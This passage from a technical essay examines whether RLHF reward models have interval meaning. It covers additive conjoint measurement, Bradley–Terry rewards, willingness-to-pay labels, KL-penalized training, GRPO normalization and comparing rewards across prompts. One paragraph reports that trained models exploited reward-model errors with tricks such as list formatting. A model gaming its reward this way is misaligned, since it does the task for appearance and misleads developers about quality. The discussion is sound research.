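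This goes too far, because the person's trade-offs appear in both representations. Steps that offset the same loss of brevity have equal differences in the additive version and equal ratios in the multiplicative one (2.72/1 and 7.39/2.72). *Measurement Theory and Engineering* illustrates the same equivalence with arithmetic, where adding whole numbers has the same structure as multiplying powers of 2, so 2 + 3 = 5 corresponds to 4 × 8 = 32. The researcher can choose whether to write equal compensation as an equal difference or an equal ratio, but the person's trade-offs determine which changes compensate for which.

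Defenders of additive scales can also point out that length and mass involve a similar choice. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe how we measure mass. A balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and we combine objects by putting them on the same pan. We then assign numbers so that the number for a combination is the sum of the numbers for its parts. But we could instead assign 2, 4 and 8 to objects of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, and multiply when we combine them. Objects of 1 and 2 kilograms would then combine to give 2 × 4 = 8, the number for 3 kilograms, and we could not show by weighing that this system was wrong.

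According to *The Conventionality of Real-Valued Quantities* (Bennett and Miller, 2023), the founders of measurement theory openly accepted that such choices are conventional. Bennett and Miller argue that using the real numbers is also a convention, proving that the rational numbers represent some quantities of this kind just as well. They warn against assuming that features of the numbers are also features of the quantity. Yet few people would give up the claim that the gap from 1 to 3 kilograms is twice the gap from 1 to 2.

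Philosophers disagree about how far the convention extends for length. Brian Ellis suggested joining rods at right angles instead of end to end. Rods of 3 and 4 meters then combine to give 5 meters, the distance between their free ends, so the squares of the usual lengths add up (9 + 16 = 25). On Ellis's scale, rods of 1, 2 and 3 meters measure 1, 4 and 9, so the gaps between them are no longer equal. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky accepted this as an alternative way to measure length. Bozin (2022) disagrees in *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement*, arguing that a theory of measurement for length leaves no room for a second combining operation that changes only the numbers. If Bozin is right, length is less conventional than the defenders of additive scales suppose, though we could still choose between sums and products.

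The comparison with mass shows that a scale can involve a convention without being arbitrary. But when a carrier loads parcels onto a truck, their masses add up, so the carrier can multiply the average mass by the number of parcels to get the mass of the load. The average of the exponentials of the masses (2, 4 and 8 for masses of 1, 2 and 3) would not help. No one combines responses as a carrier combines parcels, so additive preferences alone give no reason to average the responses' total scores rather than the exponentials of those scores.

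### Attitudes to gambles

Averages matter because a chatbot can give different responses to the same prompt, which makes each use a kind of gamble. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, there are numbers, called utilities, whose averages put the gambles in the person's order of preference. These utilities also form an interval scale. They put the responses in the same order as the part-worth totals, but the gaps between responses may differ on the two scales.

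Suppose a person must choose between a response with a total of 1 and a coin flip between responses with totals of 0 and 2. The answer depends on how the person's utilities relate to the totals:

| Utility of a response with total t | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | Average for the coin flip | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Neither |
| exp(t) | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 4.19 | The coin flip |
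| 1 − exp(−t) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.43 | The middle response |

All three people have perfectly additive preferences and rank the responses themselves the same way, so a researcher who saw only their rankings couldn't tell the people apart.

The part-worth totals do match the utilities under a condition that Keeney and Raiffa's textbook calls additive independence. It requires that preferences among gambles depend only on the chances of each level of each attribute, and not on which levels occur together. Consider two coin flips:

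- The first gives either 60% and 400 words or 70% and 300 words.
- The second gives either 60% and 300 words or 70% and 400 words.

Both coin flips give each correctness level and each length half the time, so additive independence requires the person to find them equally good. The first gives a total of 0 or 2, while the second always gives 1. The person must therefore be indifferent between the first coin flip and the middle response, as in the first row of the table. Someone who especially wants to avoid a response that is both inaccurate and long will prefer the second coin flip, which violates additive independence.

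If additive independence holds in general, a person's utility is a sum of one term per attribute. This sum also ranks the responses correctly, so by the uniqueness clause it equals the part-worth total, up to a choice of zero and unit. Asking people to compare pairs of coin flips like these could test additive independence, but ordinary preference data contain no gambles.

### Felt strength of preference

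People also seem to have a sense of how much better one thing is than another. Dyer and Sarin (1979) elicit it by asking a person to rank differences in strength of preference. In an example that Smith and Dyer take from another textbook, a new doctor rates five cities as places to work, giving San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The ratings mean that the doctor would gain more by moving from Boston to San Francisco than from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Dyer and Sarin's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* shows that such judgments can provide an interval scale without any gambles.

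This scale need not agree with the one based on trade-offs. Smith and Dyer illustrate the difference with a person who values a remaining life as

v = q × √l × u(c)

where q is quality of life, from 0 for a state comparable to death to 1 for perfect health, l is the number of years lived and u(c) is a positive number that depends on yearly spending. Differences in v represent how large an improvement feels. With years and spending fixed, v is proportional to q, so going from 0.2 to 0.6 feels as large an improvement as going from 0.6 to 1.

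The trade-offs give a different midpoint. This person finds 50 years at a quality of 0.2 as good as 10 years at 0.447, and 50 years at 0.447 as good as 10 years at 1. Raising quality from 0.2 to 0.447 therefore makes up for the same loss of 40 years as raising it from 0.447 to 1, so the midpoint between 0.2 and 1 on the trade-off scale is about 0.447. If the person starts from 45 years instead of 50, they give up 36 years instead of 40, but the midpoint is the same.

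The person's preferences are additive because the logarithm of v is a sum, but the additive scale measures the logarithm of felt strength. Smith and Dyer say that describing the curve for one attribute as straight or bent is therefore not meaningful unless the curve represents felt strength as well as order. This person's curve for quality of life is a straight line on the scale of felt strength and a logarithm on the additive scale.

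Smith and Dyer list three conditions that are together sufficient for the two scales to coincide. The first is that the preferences satisfy mutual independence. The second is difference consistency, which means that if a person prefers x to y, going from a worse outcome z to x feels like a bigger improvement than going from z to y. The third is that at least one attribute satisfies difference independence, which means that an improvement in it feels equally large whatever the levels of the other attributes. The person in the example violates this third condition because better health matters more to them the longer they expect to live. A reader might likewise feel that an extra correct detail matters more in an answer that is easy to follow.

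Difference independence matters for reward models because annotators usually rate each attribute separately. Dyer warns that anyone who builds a scale for one attribute without asking about trade-offs implicitly assumes that the scale measures strength of preference. Suppose an analyst asks the person in the health example about quality and years separately, rescales both felt scales to run from 0 to 1, and adds them with equal weights. Two years in perfect health score 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, while 18 years at a quality of 0.5 score 0.375 + 0.6 = 0.975. But the person prefers the 18 years, because 0.5 × √18 is about 2.1 and 1 × √2 is about 1.4. The analyst's formula gets the order wrong even though the person's preferences are additive. The same could happen with HelpSteer2 if annotators spaced their ratings by how large each improvement felt.

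Some economists doubt that felt strength of preference means anything. Smith and Dyer report that Mark Machina, asked to compare the strength of two preferences, would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." The answer does not correspond to any choice, real or hypothetical. Dyer replies that people are willing to compare improvements. This shows that the question makes sense to them, but not that their answers are accurate.

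Felt strength of preference may also differ from utility, which represents attitudes to gambles. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* treats the two as fundamentally different measures of preference and uses uniqueness theorems to derive how they can be related. If both are sums over the same attributes, they can differ only in their zero and unit. If felt strength is a sum and utility is a product of positive terms, utility must be an exponential function of felt strength. *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* (2015) found that the two were not equivalent in an experiment with a non-monetary decision involving several attributes. Of five families of curves, an S-shaped one best converted felt strength into utility. So a researcher who showed that part-worths matched felt strength would still not be justified in using them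 for gambles.

### The odds of a choice

The difference between two Bradley–Terry rewards has its own meaning as the log-odds of choosing one response over the other. Suppose that people usually, but not always, choose the response with the higher part-worth total, and that their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Then the rewards and the totals rank responses in the same order. Their differences are proportional exactly when the reward is also a sum of one term per attribute, which again follows from the uniqueness clause.

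This means that an improvement in one attribute must change the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other attributes are. If a reader chooses a 70% accurate response over a 60% accurate one 73% of the time when both have 400 words, the reader must also do so 73% of the time when both have 160 words. But errors may be easier to spot in a short response, so the reader might choose the more accurate one 85% of the time at 160 words, even though the trade-off between accuracy and length is the same. The log-odds would then partly measure how easy the comparison is.

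A reader who never makes a mistake can still have an additive scale, because the interviewer's method doesn't rely on errors. But no finite Bradley–Terry rewards fit that reader's choices, which always go the same way.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the odds of choosing one response over another can misrepresent how much better it is. In one pair of responses, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. If people choose the better response at the same rate in both pairs, close to 100%, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. A scale based on trade-offs could distinguish them, since a reader would presumably accept a much longer response to avoid the dangerous advice than to avoid the spelling error.

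Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, whose log-sigmoid sum works like a logical "and", make the related argument that a single Bradley–Terry reward doesn't capture diminishing returns. Suppose people prefer one response to a reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Measured from the reference, their rewards are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 and ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.9. But if the reference is already good, a reader would see little difference between the two responses.

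This matters because RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal trained model multiplies the relative probability of two responses by the exponential of the difference in their rewards. Here the difference of 2.3 multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues propose replacing the reward with the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which is a single term of their log-sigmoid sum. The two values are then ln 0.99 and ln 0.999, which differ by only 0.009, so the factor falls from 10 to 1.01.

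The reference determines where returns start to diminish. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of the reply "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the original model's responses to each prompt. Using zero as the reference for every prompt made the results worse than using the raw reward. This makes sense because each prompt's zero is arbitrary, so the curve would flatten at an arbitrary quality. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference.

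With both parts in place, training on the transformed reward led to higher win rates than training on the raw reward at any given distance from the original model. It also led to fewer responses that relied on tricks, such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to see a professional. Another reward model and a language model judged the responses, and the researchers attribute the gains partly to less exploitation of errors in the reward. The results therefore don't show that the transformed reward matches how much better people find one response than another.

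Suppose the raw reward is a sum over attributes. Applying an increasing nonlinear curve to that sum preserves the order of responses to a prompt, but the result is no longer a sum over attributes. If the transformed reward works better in training than the raw sum, then the numbers that represent trade-offs by addition are not necessarily the best numbers to average.

### Willingness to pay

Part-worths have a separate unit for each prompt, so none of this lets us compare an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no analysis of ordinary preference data can provide this comparison. Their theorem states that no algorithm that relies only on which response to a prompt is better can always select the language model a developer would most prefer.

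The proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second gives the better response to prompt 2. Two developers agree on which response to every prompt is better, but one cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. Both developers would produce the same dataset of comparisons, so the algorithm must select the same model for both, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

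Additive preferences over attributes do not avoid this problem. The two developers in the proof could make the same trade-offs between correctness and brevity on every prompt, and even have the same attitudes to gambles between responses to the same prompt, and they would still disagree about which model is better.

Whitfill and Slocum's account of a developer's preferences is also additive, with prompts in place of attributes. The value of a language model is the sum, over all prompts, of the average reward of its responses. As in the uniqueness clause, each prompt may have its own zero, but all prompts share one unit. Rankings of whole language models could in principle reveal that unit, but Whitfill and Slocum remark that a person might take weeks to decide between two models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

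Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers to compare pairs of responses and state the most they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. The labelers made more than 25,000 judgments and said that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. One labeler put 6.34 on getting a list of common data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?", while another comparison put 0.13 on a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". A reward model can learn from this data by making r(better) − r(worse) as close as possible to the stated amount. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data and under their assumptions, this method always selects the most preferred language model.

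To compare the amounts with Bradley–Terry rewards, they trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The probabilities a trained model assigns to responses imply a reward for each one. One version learned only from choices, using the Bradley–Terry model, and the other learned from the stated amounts. On pairs not used in training, the second version's rewards predicted the amounts with a 55.92% lower mean squared error.

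A model trained to predict the quantity it is tested on should have some advantage. Still, it would have gained little if the amounts had been pure noise, or if choices had already contained the same information. The result is good evidence that labelers' amounts follow a pattern that Bradley–Terry rewards miss, but not that the amounts correctly measure importance. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This is less convincing, since the model's logistic curve describes how the chance of a choice depends on the difference between two rewards, not how such differences vary from pair to pair.

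A smaller experiment tested the method against preferences between whole models. It used pairs of models built to differ on only three prompts, so that a labeler could say which was better overall. The version with amounts selected a model at least as good as the alternative in 90.27% of 401 cases, versus 83.29% for the version with choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two versions disagreed, the figures were 91.67% and 33.33%.

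In ordinary training on the full dataset, the two versions ranked almost the same share of new pairs correctly (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each pair by its stated amount, the version with amounts scored 56.7% and the other scored 52.8%. On pairs where the improvement was mainly one of style, the version with amounts did worse, scoring 55.6% compared with 66.7%. The amounts thus shifted the training toward the pairs that labelers considered important but did not improve overall accuracy.

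A willingness to pay is also a form of compensation, because the labeler gives up money for a better response, just as the person in the interviewer's example gives up brevity for correctness. Money is the same attribute for every prompt, so it can supply the common unit that part-worths lack. But treating a difference of $5 as five times a difference of $1 assumes that equal changes in money are equally valuable. Economists call this assumption quasi-linear utility, and Whitfill and Slocum adopt it throughout. A standard sequence does not make the same assumption about word count, and in the example equal changes in word count were not equally valuable.

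Smith and Dyer explain what it takes to build an additive scale from willingness to pay. Suppose a doctor finds a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor. Living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is then worth $20,000 to the doctor. To use this figure in an additive scale, an analyst has to assume that it depends on neither the prestige of the job nor the salary. The first assumption follows from mutual independence, but the second can easily fail, because a doctor who earns more may be willing to pay more to live in a better city. If both hold, Smith and Dyer agree that the amounts define a strength-of-preference scale, so a skeptic about felt strength of preference can give the scale a meaning in terms of choices.

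The assumption is more plausible for a few dollars than for a change of salary. Comparing labelers is a separate problem, because a dollar may matter more to one than to another. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes this difference but also any real difference in how much the labelers care about the quality of responses. Each judgment used in training came from a single labeler, and on a small separate set the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

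The labelers also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds no major difference between stated and actual willingness to pay, but people rarely buy one chatbot response in place of another, so labelers have little experience to draw on. The researchers also tried setting the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it, and they combined these judgments with the monetary ones in the final dataset. The relative judgments are direct ratings of strength, and a labeler who says that one improvement is worth five of another may not be willing to pay five times as much for it.

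## Which uses of a reward need interval meaning

Developers use rewards to pick responses, train language models, compare models and filter data. We can find out what each use requires by applying increasing transformations to the rewards and checking whether the outcome changes. Ordinal rewards are enough if the outcome never changes. If a nonlinear transformation changes it, the outcome depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, and those sizes need justification.

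| Does the outcome change if we... | add a different constant on each prompt? | change the unit separately on each prompt? | apply one nonlinear increasing curve to all rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses to a prompt | No | No | No |
| Training with a KL penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Group-normalized training, groups of two | No | No | No |
| Group-normalized training, larger groups | No | No | Yes |
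| Comparing two models' average rewards on the same prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the highest-scoring responses from many prompts | Yes | Yes | No |

### Picking the best response

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for responses A, B and C lead to the same choice as rewards of 0, 10 and 11, because C has the highest reward in both cases. The choices also stay the same if each prompt's rewards are put through a different increasing transformation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

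The problem with attributes that have few levels doesn't affect best-of-n. If a person ranks all 25 combinations of correctness and coherence, many sets of part-worths may fit the ranking, but best-of-n picks the same response with any of them.

### Training with a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to a prompt, and π(y) the probability that the trained model does. RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model is a positive number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, so training tries to maximize

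J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is largest when π(y) is proportional to the denominator. The ideal trained model is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use this formula as the benchmark for standard RLHF. For two responses to the same prompt, it implies that

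ln[π*(A) / π*(B)] = ln[π₀(A) / π₀(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β

Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels in r(A) − r(B). Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Wang and colleagues subtracted the mean from their HelpSteer2 score and divided by its standard deviation. The subtraction made no difference to the ideal model, and the division had the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation.

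A nonlinear transformation of the rewards does change the ideal model. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. With β equal to 1, rewards of 1, 2 and 4 lead to probabilities of about 4%, 11% and 84%. Rewards of 8, 11 and 17 lead to the same probabilities if β is 3. But with rewards of 0, 10 and 11 and β equal to 1, A almost disappears, B gets 27% and C gets 73%. The first set of rewards shifts the log-odds between B and C twice as much as those between A and B, whereas the last set shifts them only a tenth as much as those between A and B. No other value of β would bring back the 4%, 11% and 84%, because β scales both shifts in log-odds equally.

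If β stays fixed, the only change to the reward that leaves the ideal model the same is adding a constant for each prompt. This is because solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] plus a number that depends only on the prompt. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, in tasks with many steps, two rewards lead to the same policy of a related kind exactly when they differ by two sorts of adjustment. One gives extra reward for reaching a state and takes it back on leaving, and the other moves reward among possible next states without changing its average. When the task is to write a single response, these adjustments amount to a constant for each prompt.

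The unit of reward matters across prompts because developers normally use one β for all of them. Doubling the rewards on a single prompt has the same effect as halving β for that prompt only, so the model moves further from its starting point there. KL-penalized training therefore depends on how the reward gaps on one prompt compare with those on another, though not on whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

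If the rewards are sums of part-worths, equal steps in preference multiply a response's odds by equal factors. In the interviewer's example, with β equal to 1, raising the share of true claims from 60% to 70% multiplies the odds by 2.7, and so does raising it from 70% to 78%. This follows from using an additive scale but isn't a reason to use one, because the objective J averages rewards, and additive preferences alone don't justify averaging part-worth totals.

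### Normalizing within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a training method that rescales rewards before using them. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The subtraction removes the effect of the scale's zero and the division removes the effect of its unit, so a developer can use a different zero and unit for each prompt without changing the advantages.

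The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards still matter. Rewards of 1, 2 and 4 give advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Rewards of 8, 11 and 17 give the same advantages because their gaps are in the same ratio. Rewards of 0, 10 and 11 keep the same ranking but give advantages of −1.41, 0.60 and 0.81. The middle response is now above average, so training encourages it instead of discouraging it.

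Groups of two are an exception, because the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. As Vojnovic and Yun point out, training then uses only the order of the pair. In very large groups, it instead maximizes the average reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Increasing the group size from two therefore makes the method depend on the gaps between rewards, when an ordinal scale was enough before.

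GRPO doesn't need the reward model to supply a common unit for all prompts because it uses its own, the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's responses to each prompt. Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.1, and four responses to another have rewards of 1, 1, 5 and 5. The advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1 in both cases. GRPO therefore treats the two gaps as equally important, even if the first reflects a difference in wording and the second reflects the difference between safe and dangerous advice.

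With several attributes, the order of adding and normalizing matters too. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied adding the attribute scores first and then normalizing the sum. If two uncorrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second score almost completely determines what the model learns. The researchers instead normalize each score within the group before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71.

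They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. With separate normalization, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A language model judging overall quality preferred the translations trained with separate normalization to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

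Normalizing each attribute separately is a sensible fix when the units of the scores are arbitrary. It would be a mistake if the scores were true part-worths, because it would discard the trade-offs that their relative sizes represent and give every attribute a similar influence. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes another convention, normalizing each component using responses that the model wrote before reinforcement learning began. This keeps the unit stable during training, but the unit still depends on how much one model's responses happened to vary.

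### The case for order alone

Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly to find the best one, and need not do the harder task of predicting how often people will choose one response over another.

The gaps between rewards matter less as β shrinks below the value of 1 used in the earlier examples, because the ideal model then puts almost all its probability on the best response. With β equal to 0.1, response C gets more than 99.99% whether the rewards are 1, 2 and 4 or 0, 10 and 11. A developer who wants the best response and is willing to let the model move far from its starting point therefore has little reason to care about the gaps.

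The gaps in a Bradley–Terry reward also depend on an assumption about errors that choice data may not support. Sun, Shen and Ton derive the model by assuming that differences between annotators' biases follow a logistic distribution, and note that a normal distribution would also be a natural choice. Suppose people choose the better response 73% of the time in one pair and 99.9% in another. The second gap is 6.9 times the first under the logistic assumption and 5.0 times under the normal one, although the same response in each pair has the higher reward under both.

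Experiments in *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also support this. In one example, the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, both correct answers, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, an incorrect one. The researchers grouped responses whose rewards were too close to distinguish reliably and replaced each reward with the rank of its group. They then trained a language model with GRPO, using four reward models and two penalty weights, and tested it on three benchmarks. The ranks did better than the original rewards by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and there was no clear difference in the other 14.

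In one of those 14, the average score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run failed, but the runs varied too much for the fall to be significant. The overall pattern still suggests that developers lose little by discarding the gaps that current reward models produce. Gaps in general may still matter to training. GRPO treats the ranks 1, 2 and 3 as equally spaced numbers, so the researchers replaced one set of gaps with another. They also turned small differences into ties, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

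Razin and colleagues prove that even a reward model that ranks responses perfectly makes training slow if it gives similar rewards to the responses that the language model is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

To test this, they used an existing reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They made a copy that kept its ranking of responses but compressed the gaps between their rewards. They also trained other reward models, which correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. After putting all the rewards on a similar scale, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each. The true reward improved more slowly with the perfectly ranked copy than with the less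 accurate models. The ranking may therefore determine where training without a penalty would end up, but not how far it gets in the time available.

This doesn't make the gaps in the faster reward models correct. During the first few passes through the data, one inaccurate reward model worked better than the true reward, although inaccurate models stopped improving sooner. The best gaps for training can differ from the gaps in people's preferences. A developer can try several curves for the rewards and keep the one that works, as with a learning rate, without claiming that it measures anything. The developer needs interval meaning to justify the result by saying that the model balances responses according to how much better people find them.

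### Zeros and units on different prompts

The condition of correct ordering that Sun, Shen and Ton state covers any two responses, including responses to different prompts. This is more than additive preferences within each prompt can provide. Let U₁ be the part-worth totals for responses to one prompt and U₂ the totals for another. The uniqueness clause applies to each prompt separately, so we may replace each Uₓ with

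aₓUₓ + bₓ

where aₓ is any positive number and bₓ is any number. The two prompts need not share either of them.

Suppose one prompt asks for the right dose of a fever medicine, and two responses have totals of 1 and 3. Another asks for a birthday poem, and two poems have totals of 2 and 5. The better poem has a higher total than the better medical answer, and going from the worse poem to the better one raises the total more than going from the worse medical answer to the better one. If we multiply the medical totals by 5, to get 5 and 15, both conclusions reverse. The new totals represent the preferences within each prompt equally well.

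The same freedom affects comparisons of language models by average reward, which is why Whitfill and Slocum's theorem holds. Only the choice of units matters in these comparisons, because the zeros cancel when both models answer the same prompts.

A reward formula can fix the unit without establishing that a point is worth the same on every prompt. ArmoRM's weights add up to 1 on every prompt, so raising all of its adjusted scores by one point always raises the reward by one point. This treats a one-point improvement in every score as equally valuable for a medical question and a poem. If the true weights were 2 and 2 for the medical question and 0.5 and 0.5 for the poem, rescaling them to add up to 1 would make both pairs 0.5 and 0.5 and hide that the improvement is worth four times as much for the medical question.

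### Ratings as a common scale

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing Bradley–Terry rewards across prompts, but they say that rewards from a model trained on ratings can be compared this way. They are right about the training method. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt moves the predictions away from the annotators' ratings, which changes the squared error but not the Bradley–Terry loss.

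The rewards can then be compared across prompts to the extent that the ratings can. The written guidelines make the ratings more comparable because they describe a correctness score of 4 in the same words for every prompt. But HelpSteer2 annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, a procedure Wang and colleagues chose partly so that the scores would reflect how much better one response was than the other. An annotator comparing the two may give a mediocre response a high rating because the other is worse.

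*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share was 26% in the validation data of the original HelpSteer, where annotators rated each response independently, and close to zero in HelpSteer2. The datasets also differ in their annotators and in the models that wrote the responses, so the rating procedure may not be the cause of the difference. When six reward models scored HelpSteer2 responses, the share was 34% to 64%. It was 34% to 57% for the three models trained on ratings, so training on ratings didn't make the rewards vary across prompts as people's ratings do.

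*Poolwise* also tests whether differences between prompts are useful for filtering data. The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each. A reward model scores all 1,512 responses, and the test measures the average helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, of the top-scoring 30% (454 responses). Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. The six reward models reached between 3.20 and 3.33.

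The researchers then removed much of the difference between prompts by centering the scores. For each prompt, they had two small language models write 12 further responses, scored these with the same reward model, and subtracted their average score from the scores of the original four responses. Centering cannot change the order of responses to a prompt, so best-of-n tests would give the same results. But it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses, mostly by taking fewer from prompts with good candidates and more from prompts with poor ones.

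The losses for the three models trained on comparisons were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points. Bradley–Terry training does not determine how their scores compare across prompts, but the scores still contained useful information about that comparison, presumably because one network scores every prompt and applies what it learns from one to others. Wang and colleagues' warning is correct about what the training loss guarantees, but it understates what such models do in practice.

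A second experiment supports training on ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models in three ways that differed only in the target for each prompt's average score. The first version used the correct average rating, the second used the average from a randomly chosen prompt, and the third had no target for the average. Among the models with 1.7 billion parameters, the first version selected responses rated 0.11 points higher than the second's and 0.12 points higher than the third's. The third was the most accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1%, against 75.3% for the first), so accuracy within prompts poorly predicted how well a model selected responses across prompts. In a separate comparison using HelpSteer2 data, training on ratings beat Bradley–Terry training by 0.18 points.

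In a preliminary test, better selection did not measurably improve the language model. Models trained on data filtered by the centered scores performed about as well as models trained on data filtered by the original scores. The ratings are also ordinal, so a loss of 0.33 points does not correspond to a fixed amount of helpfulness.

Even a perfect result in this test would establish only a common order. Applying one increasing curve to all the rewards doesn't change which examples are in the top 30%, but adding a constant to the rewards on a single prompt can. In KL-penalized training, adding that constant doesn't change the optimal policy, but applying the curve can. A reward model could therefore be ideal for filtering data across prompts but have the wrong gaps between rewards for training, or have the right gaps and be useless for filtering.

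### Treating prompts as attributes

Sun, Shen and Ton suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such pairs tend to differ more in quality than pairs of responses to the same prompt, so annotators are less likely to choose the worse response. But it isn't obvious what it means to call a poem better than a medical answer. An annotator might ask which response does its own job better, or which is more valuable to have, and the two questions can have different answers.

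A judge could instead compare bundles, each containing one response to every prompt in a small set. Prompts then take the place of attributes, as in Whitfill and Slocum's account of whole language models. If the judge's preferences among bundles meet the theorem's conditions, each response has a part-worth, and the part-worths share a unit across all the prompts.

Suppose the medical answers have totals of 0, 1 and 2 on their own scale, and the poems have totals from 0 to 6 on theirs. A judge finds a bundle with a medical total of 1 and a poem total of 0 exactly as good as one with a medical total of 0 and a poem total of 3. One medical unit is then worth three poem units. If the scales within the prompts carry over to bundles, the judge must also find a bundle with a medical total of 2 and a poem total of 0 exactly as good as one with a medical total of 0 and a poem total of 6. If the judge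 doesn't, the scales don't carry over, even if preferences among bundles are additive.

The scales carry over in general only if mutual independence holds for all the attributes of all the responses in a bundle taken together. For example, the trade-off between the correctness of the medical answer and the length of the poem must not depend on the length of the medical answer. Independence between whole responses is not enough, because it would allow the part-worth of a medical answer in a bundle to be any increasing function of its total.

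Independence between prompts can fail. If two answers contradict each other, improving one may not help unless the other improves too. A judge who cares most about whether a chatbot is trustworthy may think that a second serious error adds little to the harm of the first. These failures should be less common if the prompts are unrelated and the judge imagines different users asking them. Solvability is also demanding, since perhaps no improvement to a poem could make up for an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. The judge would need other prompts of intermediate importance to connect the two.

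Linking many prompts in a chain would let errors build up. If each comparison of units has a typical error of 10% and the errors are independent, the error after ten links is about 32%. Comparing every prompt with the same reference prompt would keep the error between any two of them to about 14%, if the reference prompt has responses of widely varying quality. The judge would also have to treat each prompt as equally common. A developer would then weight the prompts by how often people ask them to calculate a model's average value to users.

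Bundles would provide the common unit that KL-penalized training and comparisons of average reward need, but not a common zero. Every bundle contains a response to every prompt, so adding a constant to all the part-worths on one prompt changes no comparison. Filtering responses across prompts would therefore require a further choice, such as giving the same value to leaving any prompt unanswered.

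## Testing independence with purpose-built responses

A developer who claims that the gaps between rewards are meaningful because people's preferences are additive needs evidence that they are. Existing datasets test this poorly because some combinations of attribute levels rarely occur in them and the ratings contain errors. Researchers can reduce both problems by writing the responses themselves.

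### Nine responses to one prompt

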